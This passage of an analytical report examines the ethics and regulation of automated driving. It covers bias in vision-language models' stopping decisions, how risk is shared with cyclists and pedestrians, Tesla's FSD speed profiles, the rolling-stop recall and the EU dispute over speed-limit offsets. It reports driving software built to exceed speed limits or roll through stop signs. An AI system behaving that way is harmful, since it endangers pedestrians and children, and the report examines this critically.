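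Yoldas and colleagues could not make matched copies of photographs, so they used a less direct method to test models that process images. They selected scenes in which a model had judged that the pedestrian wanted to cross and that the car needed to stop. They then asked the model whether the car should stop and, separately, what kind of person the pedestrian was. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of people it classed as having fair white skin and for none it classed as having dark skin. Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35% of women and 28% of men. SPHINX favoured people it classed as Black over people it classed as white.

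These results conflict, and the groups may have appeared in different kinds of scenes, which weakens the method. The models also contradicted themselves too often to be safe for driving. All the tests used text or still images, and most of the models were small enough to run inside a car, so the figures are weak evidence of how a finished vehicle would behave.

A possible remedy is for developers to remove details about who the pedestrian is before the model makes its decision, since the models stopped more often on average without this information. This would take some care, because the model that described the photographs mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being prompted to.

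### Who should carry the risk

Treating everyone alike may not be enough, because a collision with a car endangers a cyclist far more than the people in the car. In its 2020 report on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles, the European Commission's expert group advised that cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists, who bear more risk than they create, so that these groups get the same protection as others. It expected the cars to adapt to vulnerable people, not the other way round. The group also held that automated cars should not put any category of road user at greater risk than conventional driving does.

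If human drivers kept to the middle of the lane, this advice would rule out the lane position in the invented example, because it leaves cyclists worse off even though the total number of crashes falls. A planner could follow the advice by leaving cyclists more room, slowing down near them, or penalising differences in risk, as the Munich planner does. None of these methods determines how much delay or added risk passengers should accept for a cyclist's sake, so someone still has to choose a weight.

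Lin went further in an interview, Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, and suggested that whoever introduces a new risk to society should bear most of it. On this principle, the passengers of a self-driving car would take on risk before a cyclist did. But it is hard to decide what counts as a new risk. A self-driving car plainly adds one on a street that had no traffic before, but a car that replaces a worse human driver reduces the overall danger, so its passengers could argue that they owe the cyclist nothing extra.

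*Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) suggests that a fair division of risk with pedestrians or cyclists probably differs significantly from a fair division with people in human-driven cars. Pedestrians impose hardly any risk on their surroundings, unlike the occupants of another car.

### When everyone gains, but unequally

Supporters of self-driving cars can reply that people who gain less safety than others still gain some. CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre, distinguishes relative risk (one person's danger in a crash compared with another's) from absolute risk (how likely a crash is). It warns that buyers may reject a car that does not always put them first, overlooking that it could cut crashes by up to 90%.

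The same reasoning applies to people outside the car. Suppose that over some distance human drivers cause ten injuries to passengers and ten to pedestrians, while self-driving cars cause one to passengers and four to pedestrians. The pedestrians' share of the injuries rises from half to four fifths, but they suffer six fewer injuries. A regulator who banned the cars as unfair, in order to protect pedestrians, would therefore cause them more injuries.

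This is a strong argument for allowing such a car, as long as every group gains, but a fall in total harm doesn't show that every group has gained. Bonnefon and colleagues quote the German ethics code for automated vehicles, which makes licensing depend on "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If this refers to total harm, the code would permit a car that injured more cyclists if it saved enough passengers. The expert group's test would not permit that car, because it compares each category of road user with conventional driving.

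The argument is much weaker as a defence of particular weights. If another setting in the same car would injure two passengers and two pedestrians, both settings are far better than a human driver, so that comparison gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The manufacturer would have to explain why sparing one passenger justified injuring two more pedestrians.

Waymo's own figures are encouraging, since crashes that injured pedestrians fell by more than injury crashes overall. But the pedestrian figure covers all ages together, so the reduction could be smaller for children, the group that detectors most consistently miss.

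## Driving-style settings sold in the United States

Engineers usually decide how fast an automated car drives past a school, but Tesla gives its customers part of that choice. Its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has five speed profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max. The descriptions of these driving-style settings do not mention ethics, but the chosen profile affects every mile, whereas the Ethical Knob would matter only in a rare crash. A driver who is late can choose a faster profile to save time, at some risk to everyone nearby.

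### What the five profiles do

A chapter of the Model S owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes each profile in one line.

| Profile | How the car drives, according to the manual |
|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with minimal lane changes |
| Standard | At "normal speed", adjusted to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes |
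| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

Only the description of Sloth mentions the speed limit. Under every profile, the software also uses posted limits, navigation data, the speed of nearby vehicles and past driving by other Teslas. Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5* (2026), state explicitly that more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. They also warn that the speed FSD sets may differ from the limit, and that the driver is always responsible for the car's speed.

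Drivers used to have finer control over speed. An earlier edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a speed offset, a percentage by which the driver allowed the car to exceed the speed limit. The scroll wheel on the steering wheel once adjusted the maximum speed, but now it switches between profiles. Tesla has also changed the default profile from Standard to Sloth. Formosa's proposal relies on cautious defaults, but this one is weak because the car keeps the driver's last selection, so someone who chooses Mad Max will still have it on the next drive.

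Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* describes a columnist's drive in Hurry on an open stretch of freeway with a 65 mph limit, where the car sped up to 75 mph. Early users of Mad Max reported speeds of up to 85 mph, 5 mph more than Hurry allowed, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out FSD 14.1.2 with Faster, More Assertive ‘Mad Max’ Mode* (2025).

At 65 mph, a ten-mile trip takes 9 minutes 14 seconds. Driving at 75 mph saves 1 minute 14 seconds, and driving at 85 mph saves 2 minutes 10 seconds. Braking distance and collision energy both increase roughly with the square of the speed, so they are about 33% greater at 75 mph than at 65, and 71% greater at 85. The people in the Tesla share the added risk with drivers in neighbouring lanes, but only the people in the Tesla get there sooner.

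The same profile can also behave differently after a software update. In November 2025, a reviewer at the fan site Teslarati found that Hurry now seemed to go no more than 10 mph over the limit on highways, and that switching down to it from Mad Max made the car brake abruptly. This is one user's impression, but it illustrates a general problem with such settings, which is that the manufacturer can change what a setting does after the driver has chosen it, without changing its name.

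### The rolling-stop recall

Tesla had already sold software with settings designed to break traffic law. An earlier version had three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive. According to InsideEVs, Average and Assertive allowed the car to make an illegal rolling stop, slowing down at a stop sign without halting.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a feature that let the car enter an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must halt, at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. The feature worked only if the driver had enabled it in the profile settings, visibility was good, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, the car stopped completely.

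Tesla introduced the feature in October 2020. The company met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then decided to recall 53,822 cars. The recall was a software update that disabled the feature, so owners did not have to visit a workshop. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear.

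Many human drivers also roll through junctions, and the setting's conditions were stricter than many people's habits. But a car that failed to detect a child would treat the junction as empty and roll through.

The feature worked as designed, but Tesla removed it because entering the junction without stopping "may increase the risk of collision", according to its filing. The recall is a useful precedent for Mad Max because it shows that a deliberate design can count as a safety defect before anyone is hurt.

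A larger recall in February 2023 covered all 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD. The software could behave unsafely at intersections, and Fortune (2023) reported that it did not always follow speed limits.

### Mad Max and the regulator's reply

Tesla released its Mad Max mode in October 2025, about a week after Sloth. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, pointed out that Tesla had used the name before. Drivers soon reported on social media that cars in this mode could exceed posted speed limits.

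Later that month, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information and that the "human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying traffic laws. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Tesla did not immediately answer a request for comment but reposted a social media message praising how Mad Max weaves through traffic. The message ended, "If you are running late, this is the mode for you."

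A request for information is a much weaker step than a recall or a formal investigation. It does not mean that NHTSA considered the profile defective or had accepted it as safe.

### Investigation PE25012

NHTSA was already investigating FSD when Mad Max appeared, having opened preliminary evaluation PE25012 on 7 October 2025. In the opening document, NHTSA (2025) estimates that 2,882,566 cars have the software and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths.

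Most of the reports described cars driving into intersections against a red light or entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Six of the red-light cases ended in crashes, four of them with injuries, and at least some of the cars had stopped completely before driving on. Several red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem. Cars that entered oncoming lanes sometimes gave the driver little notice.

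The document repeats that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", but it also raises the question of whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision" by happening too suddenly for an attentive person to prevent them. If they do, holding the driver responsible will not prevent the crash, though it may settle who pays the fine.

By 3 December, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports filed under a standing federal order and 4 media reports, or 80 in all. In a letter of that date, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for:

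- the number of cars with FSD and the miles they had driven with it switched on;
- every related complaint, crash, claim and lawsuit known to the company;
- a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation;
- every warning the software gives when it is about to do something that may be illegal;
- Tesla's own view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

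The agency set a deadline of 19 January 2026 and warned that failing to answer fully could bring fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. Tesla could ask the agency to keep parts of the reply confidential.

In March 2026, Electrek reported that PE25012 was still running. It is unclear whether NHTSA had closed it or moved it to the next stage by December 2026. Also in March, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation, which concerns poor visibility, such as glare or fog, and covers nine crashes, one of them fatal.

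None of this is evidence about Mad Max in particular. NHTSA had collected the first 58 reports before Tesla released the profile. Some of the later ones could involve it, but the 33 details that NHTSA requested about each incident in its letter did not include the selected speed profile. The letter also did not list speeding among the violations under investigation, although the opening document allowed NHTSA to consider other kinds.

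The same caution applies to individual crashes. In September 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's own data confirmed its driver assistance was on when a Model 3 killed an 82-year-old in Buena Vista, New Jersey. That does not show which profile the driver had chosen.

Most of the evidence about Mad Max comes from Tesla's descriptions and users' accounts, which are enough to show that it drives faster and changes lanes more than the other profiles. To measure how much more dangerous it is, researchers would need the number of crashes and miles driven under each profile. They would also have to account for the possibility that people who choose Mad Max supervise less carefully than people who choose Sloth.

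### Who chose the speed?

Critics object to the design of Mad Max mode whether or not it has caused a crash. The Autopian, a car magazine, described it as "programmed with the ability to break laws". Electrek argued in August 2026 that the mode deliberately exceeds speed limits, and that drivers cannot trust even Standard mode to stay within them.

Tesla tells drivers in the manual, "You are driving Model S at all times." The driver picks the profile, watches the road and can take over with the brake or the steering wheel. Drivers sometimes override the software, and not always for the better. In July 2026, federal investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden FSD in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

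American law tends to support this defence. It usually penalises drivers who break traffic rules, not manufacturers whose designs make breaking them easy (Streetsblog, 2022). Nobody has prosecuted a carmaker for fitting an engine that can exceed 100 mph, or for selling cruise control that a customer then set above the speed limit.

The Autopian identified a weakness in the comparison with cruise control. The driver sets the maximum speed in cruise control, but in FSD the driver chooses a style and the software decides the maximum speed. The old speed offset was closer to cruise control, because the driver decided how far over the limit the car could go.

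Some drivers want Tesla to bring back the user-set speed limit. Electrek's editor got a speeding ticket while using FSD in July 2026 and argued that the right speed depends on the road, local enforcement and the driver's tolerance for risk, which a preset can't account for. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, refused to restore the setting, calling it an "anti-pattern", an engineer's term for a bad solution that looks like a good one. Phil Duan, a Tesla software engineer, had earlier dismissed set speeds as "a legacy concept from cruise control" and wrote that FSD treats almost all user inputs as errors.

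A driver who dislikes the car's speed can select a slower profile or press the brake, which switches FSD off, but cannot set the car to hold exactly 65 mph. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the driver is responsible for the speed at all times. It seems fairer to hold the driver responsible for choosing the Mad Max profile and for failing to intervene, and Tesla responsible for deciding how fast Mad Max may go. Lin made the same point about the makers of an ethics dial.

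Restoring the speed offset would not necessarily protect people outside the car. The editor would have set it at 15 mph over the limit, mainly to avoid a ticket. The offset would make clear who had chosen the speed, but only a cap at the legal limit would stop the car from speeding.

According to *Tesla FSD v15 startet* (Schock, 2026), version 15 of FSD, which began to reach newer Model Y cars in the United States and Canada in November 2026, slows down for speed cameras. This may benefit some pedestrians, because authorities often put cameras on dangerous stretches of road. But if the car speeds up again afterwards, slowing down mostly protects its driver from a fine.

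The defence also assumes that drivers supervise. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, doubted this in 2023, warning that people become negligent in cars that partly drive themselves. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), she said that people "are letting the cars speed" and are being injured and killed in the resulting crashes.

### Is it safer to keep up with traffic?

Supporters of the faster profiles can argue that a car obeying the speed limit is a hazard when everyone else is speeding. Other drivers come up behind it quickly, brake and change lanes to get past.

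Studies disagree on whether driving slower than other traffic raises the risk of a crash. David Solomon, of the US Bureau of Public Roads, reported in 1964 that drivers near the average speed on rural highways crashed less than slower or faster drivers. Later Australian studies reconstructed the speeds of cars in crashes and compared them with the speeds of other cars at the same places. They found that risk rose steeply for drivers who were faster than the rest and did not rise for those who were slower. This evidence is poor support for speeding, although a very slow car on a busy freeway may still be dangerous.

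Even if Solomon was right, his finding would support Standard more than Mad Max. Standard adjusts its speed to the traffic, while a car that changes lanes frequently to go faster is overtaking the traffic, which creates the differences in speed that Solomon linked to crashes. The columnist's car reached 75 mph on an open stretch of road, where there was little traffic to keep up with. The argument for keeping up with traffic is also weaker in towns, where matching the speed of nearby vehicles makes a pedestrian crossing the road no safer.

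Tesla's safety statistics for FSD as a whole cannot show whether Mad Max is safer than Standard. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) also wrote to NHTSA, based on a Reuters investigation, that the figures Tesla used to promote FSD appeared misleading and incomplete. Tesla claimed a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers with version 15, but it gave no baseline, as Nedelea noted in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*.

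### Driverless taxis

NHTSA's statement about the human behind the wheel does not help when nobody is sitting there, a problem Tesla's robotaxis have raised since they started in Austin in June 2025. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) described a service of about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. NHTSA soon began looking into reports that the cars broke traffic laws. Videos from the launch showed some of them exceeding the speed limit.

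In September 2026, NHTSA received another complaint about speed, this time about cars that run without a driver. The petition alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. In its opening document, NHTSA (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 cars and counts four incidents, three of them from videos on social media, with no crashes or injuries. The evidence is thin, and the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). But the allegation is worrying because detectors often miss children, and a faster car has less time to respond to a late detection.

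Responsibility is simpler in a robotaxi in one respect. Tesla wrote the software and runs the service, so it cannot blame a customer for choosing Mad Max or failing to brake. But traffic law mostly punishes individuals, and a police officer who stops a speeding robotaxi finds only a passenger, who did not choose the speed and has no pedals. Several teams of engineers may have made that choice months earlier.

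Waymo said in 2025 that it had made its cars more assertive because cars that were too passive held up other traffic. This resembles a driver switching from Chill to Standard, except that Waymo made the choice for all its riders at once, and for everyone who shares the road with them. A more assertive car is not necessarily more dangerous, since hesitation at a junction can confuse other drivers.

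It is unclear whether any driverless taxi service lets riders choose a driving style. If one did, a rider could press a button marked "hurry" but, unlike a Tesla owner, could not brake if the car drove too fast. Only the company, which would have decided what the button did, could stop the car from speeding.

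## The European dispute over cars that exceed the speed limit

In the United States, Tesla could sell its speed profiles before answering the regulator's questions. In Europe, an authority must approve a driver assistance system before customers may use it, so officials had to decide how far above the speed limit a driver may set a car to go. The Netherlands accepted a margin of 50% in April 2026. By November, after other governments and road-safety campaigners had objected, the margin had been reduced to 10%.

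### Approval before sale

In type approval, an authority certifies before sale that a vehicle or system meets the rules. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for whole vehicles and components. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are in use.

UN Regulation 171, an international standard for driver assistance systems, covers systems like Tesla's FSD. It specifies which manoeuvres the car may start by itself, how sharply it may corner, and when it must ask the driver to hold the wheel.

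A manufacturer whose technology does not fit the regulation can ask for an exemption under Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's law on vehicle approval. The manufacturer has to show that the technology is as safe as the rules require. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, described the later steps in a letter to the European Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). The full route is as follows:

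1. A national authority tests the technology and grants a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country.
2. Other member states may recognise that approval without repeating the tests.
3. The authority asks the Commission to extend the approval to the whole EU. The Commission drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles.
4. If the Commission grants the authorisation, Article 40 obliges it to start adapting the rules from which the technology departed.

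The vote matters for more than Tesla's cars, because if Tesla gets its exemption, the Commission must propose changes to Regulation 171, which applies to every manufacturer. Ford has already used the same route, Article 39, to get approval for hands-off driving on motorways.

### What the Netherlands approved

RDW approved FSD on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of testing against more than 400 requirements, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel as long as sensors detect that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over. RDW stressed that the car "is not self-driving" and that the driver stays responsible.

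Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page of evidence supporting the application, summarises five exemptions the company requested. Two would let the car start manoeuvres by itself and stop asking the driver to hold the wheel, on highways and on other roads, as long as a camera can watch the driver. A third would allow a manoeuvre even if the system had just been warning the driver to pay attention. A fourth concerns cornering forces. The fifth would let FSD adjust its maximum speed to the surrounding traffic in certain cases, "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit".

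Tesla's general argument is that FSD is incompatible with rules written for predictable, step-by-step software because it is a neural network that has learned from good human driving. This may be true of how the network plans a path around a parked van. The argument is less convincing for speed, because a maximum is easy to impose on any planner from outside, as Tesla later did by lowering the margin.

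### Two ways to exceed the limit

European Teslas have two functions instead of the American profiles from Sloth to Mad Max. Claims Journal (2026) described both in a report from Reuters. *Contextual Max Speed* adjusts the car's speed to the flow of traffic, and *Speed Offset* lets the driver set a margin above the legal limit, as American owners once could.

The size of the margin makes a great difference in towns.

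| Speed limit | Highest speed with a 50% offset | Highest speed with a 10% offset |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 120 km/h | 88 km/h |

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes and stops just short of a child. Braking equally hard from the same point, a car travelling at 55 km/h would hit the child at about 23 km/h, and one travelling at 75 km/h would hit the child at about 56 km/h. These figures leave out reaction time, which would make both impact speeds higher.

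Tesla's evidence for the speed exemption is a study of 708 randomly selected moments in Europe when FSD was driving above the limit it had detected. In 98% of what Tesla calls high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. In 99.9% of cases, it drove no faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

This is reasonable evidence that the car does not race past other traffic. But the study includes only moments when the car was already speeding, so it cannot show how often FSD speeds. It also compares the car with other drivers rather than with the speed limit, so if everyone nearby is doing 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, a Tesla doing 65 passes the test. The study does not count crashes, so it cannot show how the extra speed affects the risk to someone crossing the road.

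Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features, depending on the type of road. But these figures come from North America, and Tesla acknowledges that its fleet studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. RDW warned in April that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable.

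Tesla's engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that the company attributed to FSD. By a common statistical rule of thumb, that record is still compatible with a true rate of one such collision per 264,000 miles or so.

### Sweden's objection and the driver's responsibility

The clearest objection came from the Swedish Transport Administration, which manages the country's state roads. In an April letter to the committee, it asked that FSD's ability to exceed speed limits be removed. It recommended that, if Tesla kept the function, the committee "vote against the proposed introduction", as quoted in World Auto Forum's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*.

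Sweden's vote belongs to a different agency, the similarly named Swedish Transport Agency, which approves vehicles. It had raised its own concerns with Tesla and RDW, including at a two-hour meeting on 4 June, and was still working out a Swedish position that month. On 1 September, the Swedish government announced that it wanted EU-wide approval of systems such as FSD, according to BASENOR's *Tesla Drops Massive FSD Safety Dataset Ahead of Oct 6 EU Vote* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog. This does not necessarily contradict the letter, because a government can want such systems approved and still want the speeding function removed.

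Finland and Norway had concerns too, although Norway is outside the EU and has no vote. EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* lists the Nordic regulators' worries as icy roads, fast rural roads, collisions with moose, the tolerance for speeding, and a product name that could lead drivers to trust the car too much. France and Croatia also questioned the 50% margin, though Croatia later approved the system.

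Estonia shared the concern about speeding but approved FSD. An Estonian transport official said the driver retains ultimate responsibility under a supervised system. Denmark also approved FSD on the basis of the driver's responsibility, according to Vimal (2026). Tesla takes the same position on Speed Offset, which InsideEVs summarised as the car doing the driving while the human is ultimately in control and can take over at any time.

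Carmakers had already made points that support this argument before Tesla applied. During the UN talks on Regulation 171 in 2023, their international association, OICA, wanted drivers to decide on speed. According to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, OICA said that sometimes only the driver can decide, because of misread signs, ambiguous situations, traffic flow and inaccurate speedometers.

These are good reasons for letting a driver correct the car. They justify a small margin, or an override when the software misreads a sign, but not a margin of 50%, because no speedometer is that inaccurate. A carmaker that uses them to defend driver corrections should accept that they also count against Contextual Max Speed, in which the software decides the speed.

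Misread signs can also make a speed offset more dangerous, because the car adds the margin to the limit it detects. If it reads a 30 km/h zone as 50 km/h, even a 10% offset allows 55 km/h, which is 83% over the true limit. A driver who relies on the setting might not notice. In November, Woodard's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (2026) reported study results that included misidentified road signs as well as speeding. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) had reported similar findings the month before. By then, Belgium had already approved the system.

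### How RDW defended its tests

In June 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading marketing (summarised in NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). On 16 June, the responsible Dutch minister, Vincent Karremans, acknowledged in parliament that people could doubt Tesla's claims but said that the disputed one had played no part in the assessment (Nieuws.nl's *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen*, 2026). The next day, NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that RDW also denied having been misled.

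RDW then gave a fuller account in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Its staff had tested the system for more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in over 1,000 test runs. They had also compared test vehicles that had FSD with recent Teslas that did not, using data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. RDW checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts reviewed the company's statistics. Since the approval, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with FSD "without any relevant incidents". Tesla has to report to RDW every month, rather than the usual once a year.

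This answers the accusation that RDW simply took Tesla's word, but it does not settle whether the system is safe in ordinary use. Test vehicles usually have trained drivers, who may supervise the system better than a commuter who has grown used to it. The Dutch cars had averaged only about 600 kilometres each, so their owners had had little time to become careless. RDW also did not define what counts as a relevant incident, and the term may not cover a car doing 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone without hitting anyone.

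RDW had also softened its main claim. In April, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict monitoring of the driver, but in June it called the system "at least as safe". ETSC even disputed that such systems improve safety. Its letter cited American insurance research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and a March finding by US investigators that drivers' overreliance on driver assistance had contributed to two fatal crashes.

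### The claim that Speed Offset is illegal

ETSC had already pointed out in a letter to national transport ministers that drivers could set the system, "by design", to exceed the speed limit (ETSC). On 29 September, it published a position paper on the two speed functions. In the accompanying statement, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC urged the Commission and the member states to reject both.

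The two functions raise different legal questions. Tesla requested an exemption for Contextual Max Speed, which adjusts the maximum speed to traffic, and so concedes that this function conflicts with Regulation 171. The dispute about it is therefore whether a car that follows speeding traffic can be as safe as one that obeys the limit. Speed Offset uses a margin that the driver sets, and none of the five requests on Tesla's page mentions one. If Regulation 171 prohibits such a margin, as ETSC maintains, Speed Offset would also need an exemption. Otherwise, Tesla would not have to prove anything about its safety under Article 39.

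ETSC had also asked RDW in April whether the parts of FSD that do not conflict with Regulation 171 had been approved under the regulation's ordinary requirements. This matters because an exemption should cover only the rules it names. RDW approved the system with Speed Offset included, so it presumably considered the function lawful. No court has ruled on either view, and the member states can reject a function they consider unsafe without deciding whether it is also illegal.

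### From 50% to 10%

In October, Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced a compromise that his ministry had reached with Tesla in September. According to Schock (2026), in *Tesla-FSD*, Tesla would rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving in the EU and cap the margin over the speed limit at 10%. In return, Germany would support EU-wide approval. At that point, only the ministry had confirmed the deal.

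On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved changes to the system, including the new name. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that the changes also included the cut in the speed margin from 50% to 10%, which Tesla had requested, and attributes the figures to RDW. 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same announcement, adds that the offset returns to zero each time the car starts, and that the other speed functions are off unless the driver turns them on. Cars with Tesla's HW4 computer receive the changes through a software update.

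The reset may matter as much as the cap. An American driver's last profile carries over to the next drive, but a European driver now has to choose a margin again on every trip, and many will probably not bother. This is close to Formosa's proposal for ethics settings.

RDW did not have to amend its approval documents for these changes, because the original approval still applied under the same conditions. The most disputed number in the system could therefore be cut by four fifths without a new approval, which suggests that the original approval had not depended on that number. An increase would presumably get a stricter check, but a cap that the member states wrote into the EU-wide decision would be harder to reverse.

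### Before the meeting of 15 December

Supporters had expected the committee to vote on 6 October, but it did not. The next meeting was postponed from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed the 15 December date to Reuters (The Star, 2026, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*). The draft agenda is the first to mention a possible vote, though another postponement would not be surprising.

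EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Twelve countries, most recently Italy, have approved the system nationally, but recognising the Dutch approval does not oblige a country to vote for EU-wide approval in the committee. Many of the twelve also have small populations. Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's population, which helps explain why Tesla accepted Germany's conditions even though Germany has not allowed the system on its own roads.

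The 10% cap has not settled everything. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reported on 2 December that, according to a letter from the Commission, everyone involved still thought technical changes were necessary to resolve safety concerns. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. Drivers must now hold the wheel when travelling above 130 km/h, and the system warns inattentive drivers earlier.

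If the draft decision passes, the approval will apply throughout the EU without each country having to recognise it. If it fails, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months, and tens of thousands of owners will lose a function they already use. This puts pressure on governments that recognised the approval in the spring, because if they vote against it in December, they would have to explain to their own drivers why they took the system away.

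### Who could take part

Most of the important decisions took place out of public view.

| Decision | Who made it | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Approval with a 50% margin | RDW | An explanation once the decision had been made |
| Recognition in other countries | National authorities | Announcements, without new tests |
| The 10% cap | The German ministry and Tesla | The minister's statement the following month |
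| Changes to the approved system | RDW, at Tesla's request | A notice |
| EU-wide approval | Member states in committee | An agenda |

RDW has a legal reason for its silence, since manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information during an application. When Tesla publicised its application on social media in November 2025, RDW said little more than that Tesla was due to demonstrate compliance in February. This left Tesla free to campaign in public while the authority judging the system could not discuss the details. Months after the Dutch approval, Tesla published a large amount of its own evidence, but it chose what to include.

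ETSC complained that the committee meets behind closed doors and gives outside groups no formal way to ask questions or give their views. Electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026) reported that ETSC also called the committee unelected. That criticism is only partly fair, because the members represent elected governments and the Dutch parliament questioned its minister publicly. The stronger complaint is that outsiders cannot find out which argument persuaded a government. Sweden's letter, the plainest official statement against the speeding function, became public only because Reuters obtained it.

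ETSC asked the Commission to hold public discussions and call a vote only after these reached consensus, but that would let a single determined opponent, or Tesla itself, block a decision indefinitely. Publishing the test results, the draft decision and each country's reasons before the vote would address most of ETSC's complaint without giving anyone a veto.

EU law lets countries recognise RDW's approval without testing the system themselves, as Slovenia did, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. At a working group on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would also analyse how the cars performed in countries that adopted its approval. RDW replied that if situations arose in a country, it would discuss them with that country's authorities (ETSC). The reply does not make clear who would look for a pattern across all these countries.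 Europe also has no counterpart to the American board that investigates crashes (ETSC, *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*).

The closed process eventually produced a safer setting because several governments had to agree, which allowed Germany to demand a lower margin than the Netherlands had accepted. But by then the software with the 50% margin had been in use on Dutch roads for nearly seven months, so requiring approval before sale did not by itself prevent a setting that many officials found unacceptable.

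### Does the driver's responsibility answer the objection?

Estonia's argument has some merit for Speed Offset, because the driver chooses how far the car may exceed the limit and can brake at any time. The comparison with a powerful engine therefore fits Speed Offset better than Mad Max.

Even so, speeding in an ordinary car takes continuous effort from the driver, who may slow down on seeing a school or a crowded pavement. With an offset, the driver chooses once, and the car can then drive through a town at 75 km/h with the driver's hands off the wheel until the driver intervenes. Drivers who rely too heavily on the system, as ETSC fears, are less likely to intervene.

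Holding the driver responsible also serves a different purpose from type approval, which is supposed to keep dangerous designs off the road before they cause a crash. If the driver's responsibility were enough, RDW would not have needed to test the braking or the driver monitoring either, because the driver is responsible for those too. The argument would justify letting cars exceed the speed limit by 50% as easily as by 10%, and Germany evidently did not accept it in that form.

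The argument is again weaker for Contextual Max Speed because the software chooses the speed, as it does with Mad Max. Leaving the function off by default makes the driver's decision to use it more deliberate, but holding the driver liable does not shorten the car's braking distance.

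## Tampering by owners and intrusion by outsiders

A 10% cap on speeding protects pedestrians only while it remains in the car's software. An ethics setting, whoever chose it, also works only while it remains there. Owners, technicians and intruders may all be able to change the software after a car leaves the factory, and a safeguard that stops one of them may not stop another.

### Mistakes, deliberate changes and intrusion

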